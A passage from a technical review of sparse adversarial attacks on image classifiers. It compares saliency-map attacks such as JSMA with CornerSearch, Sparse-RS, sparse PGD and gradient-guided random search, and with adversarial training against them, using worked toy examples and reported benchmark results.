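Hoyer sparsity is 0 if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one entry is non-zero. The toy classifier's map for class A is (2, 1, 0.5, 1), with an L1 norm of 4.5 and an L2 norm of 2.5, so its sparsity is (2 − 1.8)/(2 − 1), or 0.2. The map for class B, (1, 3, 1, 0.5), scores 0.36 because the second pixel's entry is much larger than the others.

For a two-layer network that distinguishes frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, the Hoyer sparsity of the saliency maps rose from about 0.12 after ordinary training to 0.20 after adversarial training. The increase is modest. A map of 3,072 values would score 0.12 if it had about 2,390 equal nonzero values and the rest were zero, and 0.20 if it had about 1,980. A map of Gaussian noise would score about 0.21.

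Sparsity rose with the training budget on both larger tests, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, by every measure the researchers used. Training with L2 attacks made the CIFAR-10 network more robust and reduced the L1 norm of its gradients, but did not make them sparser by the Hoyer measure. Even in the sparse maps, most derivatives were close to zero but very few were exactly zero, so adversarial distance, which counts non-zero entries, would hardly change.

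### Whether a sparser map helps a sparse attacker

A sparser map may leave fewer useful pixels, but an attacker who changes only a few pixels can still succeed if each one has a large effect. Suppose three linear classifiers each take four white pixels as input and give the correct class a lead of 1.5. The table shows what an attacker has to do to reduce the lead to zero.

| Derivatives of the lead | Hoyer sparsity | L-infinity budget needed | Pixels needed |
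|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.375 | 2 |
| (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.11 | 0.6 | 2 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The classifier with the sparsest map is the most robust to L-infinity attacks and the least robust to sparse ones. In the middle row, the map became sparser because the smaller derivatives shrank, and the attacker still has to change two pixels. Hoyer sparsity depends only on the relative sizes of the derivatives, so it cannot distinguish shrinking the small ones from growing the large ones. Whether a sparse attack succeeds depends on how large the largest derivatives are compared with the lead, and on whether those derivatives still hold after a large change.

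Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, set out a general rule for matching a linear classifier's weight penalty to the attack. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which makes the weights sparse, protects best against small changes to every input. If the attacker concentrates the change on a few inputs, the best protection is a penalty on the largest weight, which makes the weights more even.

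They tested this on a spam filter with 200 word features and a detector for malicious PDF files with 114 keyword counts. Under sparse attacks, the classifier with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly on both tasks. But evenness alone did not predict security. On the PDF data, a classifier with less even weights resisted better than a standard one, because the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. A version of JSMA that can only brighten pixels is similarly restricted, so a map's overall sparsity may be a poor guide to the pixels the attack can use.

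A theoretical model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* shows how adversarial training can create this weakness, although the paper does not discuss sparse attacks. Each input has one strong feature, equal to the correct label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and many weak features that each lean slightly towards the correct label. The table uses 10,000 weak features, each with an average lean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 1.

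| Classifier uses | No attack | Every feature moves by up to 0.08 | One feature moves by up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training gives a linear classifier in this model 95% accuracy under any L-infinity budget below 1, the same accuracy the strong feature alone provides. Reversing that one feature defeats a classifier that relies on it. A large change to a single feature barely affects the ordinary classifier, which instead fails when every feature changes slightly.

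Images are less extreme, since neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information and no single pixel determines the class. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tested adversarially trained networks with L0 attacks on 500 images per dataset. On MNIST, the networks trained against L2 or L0 attacks were the most robust, ahead of the one trained against L-infinity attacks. L2 training was also the kind that did not make saliency maps sparser in Lunk and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Although they come from different datasets, the two results together are evidence against treating a sparse map as a sign of robustness to sparse attacks.

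However, training against dense attacks seems to help when the attacker's changes must also be hard to see. Under that constraint, the networks trained against L-infinity and L2 attacks showed some robustness to the 2019 attacks. This fits the first-order argument, since smaller derivatives limit the effect of a small change even if the attacker chooses the best pixels.

The evidence is less favourable when the size of each change is unlimited. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) reports that adversarial training alone failed to protect MNIST and CIFAR classifiers against L0 attacks. Training on sparse attacks works better. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), a CIFAR-100 network trained this way was 52.8% accurate against an attacker who could change ten pixels.

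## Testing saliency rankings against the model's real response, 2019 to 2026

A saliency-map attack ranks pixels by their derivatives, which describe the effect of a tiny change, but it usually changes the chosen pixels by the maximum amount allowed. Since 2019, researchers have built sparse attacks that test a full change on the model and keep it only if it helps. They have also measured how well the derivatives predict the effect of such changes.

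### A slope and a full step

An untargeted attacker has to push the correct class's lead over the highest other class below zero. Suppose two black pixels of an image affect this lead as follows, where v is the pixel's new brightness:

First pixel: lead = 1 − 2v + 3v²

Second pixel: lead = 1 + 0.5v − 2v²

| Brightness | First pixel, predicted from slope | First pixel, actual | Second pixel, predicted from slope | Second pixel, actual |
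|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Based on the slope at zero, turning the first pixel white should change the label, but it doubles the original label's lead instead. Brightening the second pixel alone does change the label, but an attack that ranks pixels by slope would never do so. JSMA recomputes its derivatives after each step, but by then the first pixel is already white and no longer in the search domain.

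Something similar happens in real networks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* trained a CIFAR-10 network against a weak sparse attack that takes a single gradient step and changes 20 pixels. The researchers then applied only part of each perturbation and measured accuracy:

| Share of the change applied | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
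| Accuracy | 77.5% | 69.8% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 90.4% |

Applying a fifth of the change lowered accuracy by eight points, but applying the full change raised it well above its starting value. A stronger attack that could also change 20 pixels reduced accuracy to 0%, so the network was not robust. The paper concludes that the one-step attack had chosen the wrong pixels, since making its changes smaller did not help.

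### Trying every pixel

An attacker can avoid the problem by measuring the full effect of changing each pixel. CornerSearch, the black-box attack in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, sets every pixel in turn to each of the eight colours whose red, green and blue channels are each 0 or 1. It then ranks the changes by how much each one raised the logit of a wrong class relative to that of the correct class.

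If no single change is enough, the attack combines k changes from the N best, drawing the i-th best with probability (2N − 2i + 1)/N². With N = 100, it is 199 times as likely to draw the best change as the hundredth. It tries many combinations of two changes, then of three, and so on until the label changes or it reaches a limit.

CornerSearch measures the effect of each single-pixel change exactly, but only on the original image. Two pixels that are effective when changed alone may have little effect when changed together. The measurements also take 8,192 classifications for a CIFAR-10 image and about 401,000 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image.

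### Random swaps

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, dropped the ranking altogether. Their attack, Sparse-RS, needs only the model's class scores:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Swap some of them for other random pixels with random extreme colours, restoring the pixels that drop out.
3. Run the model on the new image. Keep the swap if the loss has fallen, and otherwise undo it.
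4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack succeeds or reaches its query limit.

For an untargeted attack, the loss is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The attack swaps fewer pixels at once as it proceeds, going from about eight to one on ImageNet with a budget of 50 pixels.

Gradient masking cannot directly interfere with Sparse-RS, because the attack uses no derivatives. In the four-pixel toy classifier with rounding, the saliency map is zero everywhere. A one-pixel version of Sparse-RS would choose among eight changes, since it can set each of the four pixels to 0 or 1. Two of these change the label from A to B. Darkening the first pixel gives logits of 0.5 and 1, and brightening the second gives 1.5 and 3. The search would need four tries on average to find one of them.

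Random search becomes practical when the attack keeps only changes that improve the result. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives the example of a 1,024-pixel image in which changing any of 50 pixels would help the attacker. The attacker may change 20 pixels and needs ten of them to be helpful ones. If the attack tries a new random set at every step, regardless of the result, it needs roughly 70 million steps or more. If it swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements, it needs about 300. The example assumes that the pixels' effects add together.

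Croce and colleagues compared Sparse-RS with PGD₀ and JSMA-CE, a version of JSMA adapted to ImageNet. JSMA-CE uses the gradient of the loss instead of the full Jacobian and picks single pixels instead of pairs. PGD₀ takes a gradient step on all pixels, then keeps the changes to only k of them. The table gives the classifier's accuracy when the attacker may change 50 pixels and accept any wrong label, and the attack's success rate with 150 pixels and a randomly chosen target label.

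| Attack | VGG-16 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy | VGG-16 targeted success | ResNet-50 targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-CE, white-box | 57.4% | 60.4% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| PGD₀, white-box | 13.0% | 18.8% | 62.8% | 67.8% |
| CornerSearch, black-box | 18.0% | 28.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse-RS, black-box | 1.8% | 4.2% | 98.2% | 95.6% |

Sparse-RS could make up to 10,000 queries per image in untargeted attacks and 100,000 in targeted ones. Half of the untargeted attacks on VGG-16 needed 88 queries or fewer.

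JSMA-CE also did better as a black-box attack, with derivatives estimated from the model's outputs, than as a white-box attack with exact derivatives. The black-box version lowered VGG-16's accuracy to 50.4%, and the white-box version lowered it to 57.4%. A likely reason is that the black-box version tested a new set of 50 pixels on the model every ten queries, while the white-box version built up a single set.

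Croce and colleagues also tested two MNIST classifiers, ABS and Binary ABS, which run an optimisation for every prediction. Calculating derivatives through this optimisation takes too much computation to be practical. With 12 pixels changed, earlier black-box attacks had left both models at least about 70% accurate on 100 digits. Sparse-RS reduced accuracy to 45% for ABS and 49% for Binary ABS, so the models had seemed robust partly because the earlier attacks were weak.

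### Sparse projected gradient descent

Random search is slow when there are many pixels to choose from and the derivatives contain useful information. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, adapted projected gradient descent to an L0 budget by splitting the perturbation into two parts:

δ = p · m

Here p holds a proposed change for every pixel, and the mask m is 1 for the k pixels that change and 0 for the rest. The attack updates p with sign steps, as an L-infinity attack does. Since a binary mask has no useful derivative, the attack gives each pixel a continuous score and puts the k highest-scoring pixels into the mask. If k is 2 and the scores are 1.2, 0.9 and −0.3, the mask contains the first two pixels. If later updates raise the third score to 1.0, that pixel replaces the second.

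The attack updates the scores by differentiating a smooth function in place of the selection step, much as BPDA does with a filter. Small updates often leave the mask unchanged, so the attack draws new random scores after three steps without a change.

The attack has two versions. The projected version updates p only for pixels in the mask, which refines the current choice. The unprojected version updates p for every pixel, so a pixel that enters the mask later already has a promising value. Neither version checks whether a step helped before taking the next one.

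Zhong and Liu combined both versions with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. Each attack runs for up to 10,000 steps on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the previous attacks, and an image counts as misclassified if any of the three succeeds.

### Networks trained against sparse attacks

Adversarial training needs an attack that works within a few steps, which rules out Sparse-RS. Zhong and Liu used 20 steps of sparse projected gradient descent. Their first method, sAT, trains the network to label the attacked images correctly. The second, sTRADES, also trains it on clean images and encourages similar predictions for the clean and attacked versions. On CIFAR-10, they let the attack change 120 pixels during training and 20 in the tests.

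The table compares these networks with an ordinary one and with the most robust network from each type of dense adversarial training. L1 training limits the sum of the absolute changes to pixel values. Zhong and Liu trained the last network listed with the dense group against PGD₀. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Sparse projected gradient descent, better version | Sparse-RS | Ensemble |
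|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 84.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| L2 | 91.8 | 15.8 | 18.8 | 14.1 |
| L1 | 80.7 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| PGD₀ | 90.0 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| sAT | 84.5 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| sTRADES | 89.8 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

The network trained against PGD₀ was 61.1% accurate against PGD₀ and 4.5% against the ensemble. Sparse projected gradient descent also makes sAT look twice as robust as it is. Zhong and Liu call this gradient masking and attribute it to the L0 budget, because limiting a step to k pixels can turn it far from the gradient's direction.

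Faster training can match these results. "Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing" found that cutting the training attack from 20 steps to one lowered sAT to 0.0% and sTRADES to 31.0%. Adding noise to the images and softening the labels with the network's own past predictions raised one-step sTRADES to 63.0%, with 50 minutes of training instead of five and a half hours. The same changes raised the 20-step version to 65.5%.

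### What the ensemble missed

Zhong and Liu also attacked square patches, and the results show that the ensemble overestimates the robustness of both networks. Two patches of 3 × 3 pixels contain at most 18 pixels, so an attacker with a budget of 20 scattered pixels could choose the same pixels. The patch attacks reduced sTRADES to 46.7% accuracy, compared with 61.7% under the scattered-pixel attacks.

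The gap is larger on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. sAT's accuracy was 61.2% when the ensemble could change 200 scattered pixels, but 10.0% under two 10 × 10 patches, which also cover at most 200 pixels. The scattered-pixel attacks therefore missed successful perturbations for about half of the images.

Zhong and Liu take the patch results to mean that sparse training fails to protect against a new type of perturbation. That is probably true, but the original threat model already includes patches within the pixel budget. An attack that swaps scattered pixels may struggle to find these patches because their pixels may have little effect until most of them are in place.

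### How far off a derivative can be

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how well derivatives predict the effect of full pixel changes and used the results to design a new attack. It starts from an error bound. Let g be the derivatives of the correct class's lead with respect to one pixel's C colour channels, and v the change to that pixel. The derivatives predict that the lead will change by g · v. If Δm is the actual change, then

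|Δm − g · v| ≤ λC/2

The constant λ limits how fast the derivatives can change as the pixel changes, so it measures curvature. The bound comes from adding up the error along the path from the old colour to the new one. For a grey image, C is 1. The first pixel at the start of the section has a slope of −2 and a curvature of 6, so its error can be at most 3. For a full step, the predicted change was −2 and the actual change was +1, so the error is exactly 3.

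Two scores use this prediction. The add score Φ is the largest predicted fall in the lead from changing a pixel that the attack has not yet changed:

Φ = Σ over channels of max(−g(1 − x), g·x)

Here x is the current value. The first term is the gain from raising the channel to 1, and the second is the gain from lowering it to 0. If Φ is greater than λC/2, the change is certain to reduce the lead. The drop score κ = −g · v estimates how much an already changed pixel contributes to the attack, so a pixel with a low score can be restored with little loss to the attack.

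In the four-pixel toy classifier, the derivatives of A's lead are (3, −4, −0.5, 0.5). The add scores are as follows:

| Pixel | Current value | Best change | Add score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | Darken to 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Brighten to 1 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Brighten to 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.4 | Darken to 0 | 0.2 |

Changing either of the first two pixels can overcome A's lead of 1.55. Like Taylor JSMA, the score accounts for how much further a pixel can change, but it has no sign conditions, so the third and fourth pixels also count. The predictions are exact because the toy classifier is linear.

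### Predicted and true effects

To test the predictions on real networks, the researchers ran a search on images outside their final test set and paused it before step 1,000. For each image that did not yet fool the network, they computed the true effect of adding each unchanged pixel to the attack and of dropping each changed one. The table gives correlations between predicted and true effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The nine robust CIFAR-10 networks come from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models.

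| Networks | Adding a pixel, size of effect | Adding a pixel, ranking | Dropping a pixel, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| sAT | −0.29 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| sTRADES | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| Ordinary ImageNet | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| Four robust ImageNet | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

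The derivatives predicted the effect of adding pixels only weakly on the robust CIFAR-10 networks and barely at all on ImageNet, where their correlation with the size of the effect ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. On sAT and sTRADES, the ranking was slightly worse than a random one.

The same was true of the highest-ranked pixels, which a saliency-map attack would change first. On two of the robust ImageNet networks, the researchers compared predicted and true effects for the top 0.1% of pixels, about 50 per image. A negative number means the correct class loses part of its lead.

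| Network | Predicted change in lead | True change |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | −0.074 | +0.020 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | −0.079 | +0.053 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | −0.564 | −0.110 |

On the ImageNet networks, changing the pixels with the largest derivatives hurt the attack on average. Their effects were also the most nonlinear. On CIFAR-10, changing the top-ranked pixel helped the attack, but by less than a fifth of the predicted amount.

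These measurements probably understate how useful derivatives are at the start of an attack. By step 1,000 the search had already made the easy improvements, and the images it had fooled quickly were no longer in the sample. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the model's response confirmed swaps proposed using derivatives 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as Sparse-RS's random swaps before step 100, and 2.1 to 4.6 times as often before step 1,000. On three robust ImageNet networks, the ratio fell below 1.

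### Five rules and one attack

The measurements led to five rules for an attack called gradient-guided random search (GRS):

1. Accept a swap only if it improves the true loss.
2. Choose pixels to add from a loose version of the derivative ranking, because its top is unreliable.
3. Choose pixels to drop from a stricter ranking, because drop scores are often more reliable.
4. Set a new pixel's colour from the signs of its derivatives, and do not spend further steps adjusting it.
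5. Do not propose the same pixel again until the attack has accepted a swap.

A temperature, T, controls how closely the attack follows a ranking. The attack rescales the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then draws pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the rescaled score. At T = 4, which GRS uses for adding, a pixel with a rescaled score of 8 is about 7 times as likely to be drawn as one with a rescaled score of 0. At T = 1, which GRS uses for dropping, it would be about 3,000 times as likely.

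The fourth rule uses signs because choosing a colour needs only three of them, while choosing a pixel requires comparing thousands of uncertain scores. The colour the signs suggested was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

The rankings stay the same until the attack accepts a swap, so without the fifth rule the attack would keep proposing the same few top-ranked pixels.

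The full attack begins with k random pixels and random values, and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the add score of every unchanged pixel and the drop score of every changed one.
2. Draw the pixels to add and to drop, leaving out recently proposed ones.
3. Restore the dropped pixels and give the added ones the colours that their signs suggest.
4. Run the model and compute its derivatives at the new image.
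5. If the correct class's lead has fallen, keep the swap and the new derivatives, and allow all pixels again. Otherwise return to the previous image.

As in Sparse-RS, the attack swaps fewer pixels at a time as it runs. Misleading derivatives can slow the attack but cannot move it to a worse image.

### Results against the ensemble

The paper defines one unit of compute as 10,000 forward passes, whether on one image or spread across 10,000, and counts a backward pass as two forward passes. A 10,000-step attack with GRS therefore uses 3 units per image. The ensemble uses up to 7, with 3 for each version of sparse projected gradient descent and 1 for Sparse-RS. The table gives the accuracy of selected networks in percent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. XCiT is an adversarially trained vision transformer.

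| Network | Pixels | Sparse projected gradient descent, better version | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 training | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
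| ImageNet, ordinary | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, XCiT | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

GRS was stronger than the ensemble or within one percentage point of it in 17 of the 18 main settings, and significantly stronger in 8. The exception was the CIFAR-10 network with L2 training. In timed runs on three CIFAR-10 networks, GRS was 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as running all three ensemble members on every image.

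Both versions of sparse projected gradient descent left 75% to 84% of images correctly classified on sAT and sTRADES, compared with 35% to 61% for Sparse-RS. Zhong and Liu had attributed this weakness to the shape of the L0 budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* instead attributes it to the attack accepting every step, and its own tests support this. When GRS accepted every swap, accuracy under attack rose by 9.1 to 29.2 points, more than after any other change to the method.

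The ranking mattered much less. On five CIFAR-10 settings, choosing pixels uniformly at random instead of by derivative made an earlier version of GRS only 0.5 to 1.3 points worse. Choosing colours at random made it 0.9 to 2.5 points worse. The complete attack still beat Sparse-RS by 2.6 to 7.8 points on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, and by 1.8 to 13.9 points on ImageNet with 50 pixels.

Even GRS misses successful perturbations. XCiT's accuracy falls from 26.4% to 23.4% when an image counts as misclassified if either GRS or the ensemble fools the model. On sTRADES, GRS left 58.0% of images correctly classified, well above the 46.7% that Zhong and Liu measured with two small patches.

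### Defences tested only with JSMA

A defender who tests only with JSMA cannot tell whether an attack failed because few adversarial examples exist or because JSMA picked the wrong pixels. In the Sparse-RS comparison, an undefended VGG-16 kept 57.4% accuracy under JSMA-CE but only 1.8% under a better attack. A defence with no effect could therefore appear to give 57.4% accuracy if tested only with JSMA-CE. The original JSMA, which selects pixels in pairs, might do better than JSMA-CE, but it is too slow to run on ImageNet.

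Results from GreedyPixel, a 2025 attack, also indicate how much a fixed ranking can miss. GreedyPixel ranks pixels by their derivatives at the original image and never revises the ranking. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, it left 48% to 69% of images correctly classified, while GRS left 3% to 12%. JSMA updates its ranking during the attack, so it might leave fewer images correctly classified than GreedyPixel does.

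Preprocessing could make the ranking even worse, because rounding and edge masks can mean that the derivatives fail to reflect the effect of a full change to a pixel. Earlier tests of preprocessing against sparse attacks, such as those of the inpainting defence by Zuo and colleagues, used adversarial examples already generated by JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, so they could not show whether a search on the preprocessing and classifier together would find other pixels.

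None of the papers on Sparse-RS, sparse projected gradient descent or GRS reports a test with a median filter, JPEG compression or edge extraction in front of the classifier. Sparse-RS would be the easiest to run on such a system, because it needs only the final class scores. GRS could use BPDA to estimate derivatives through the filter. A poor estimate would produce worse proposals, but GRS would still check each one against the whole system's output.

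With random preprocessing, a swap can appear to help by chance, so the attacker would have to average several runs before accepting it. A median filter can erase any single changed pixel in a flat area, so swapping scattered pixels one at a time may never reduce the loss, even if a solid block of changed pixels would survive the filter. Croce and colleagues also built a patch version of Sparse-RS, which moves and recolours a square block and would therefore test a median filter better than scattered pixels. With a 20 × 20 patch and no preprocessing, it fooled VGG-16 on 87.8% of ImageNet photographs.
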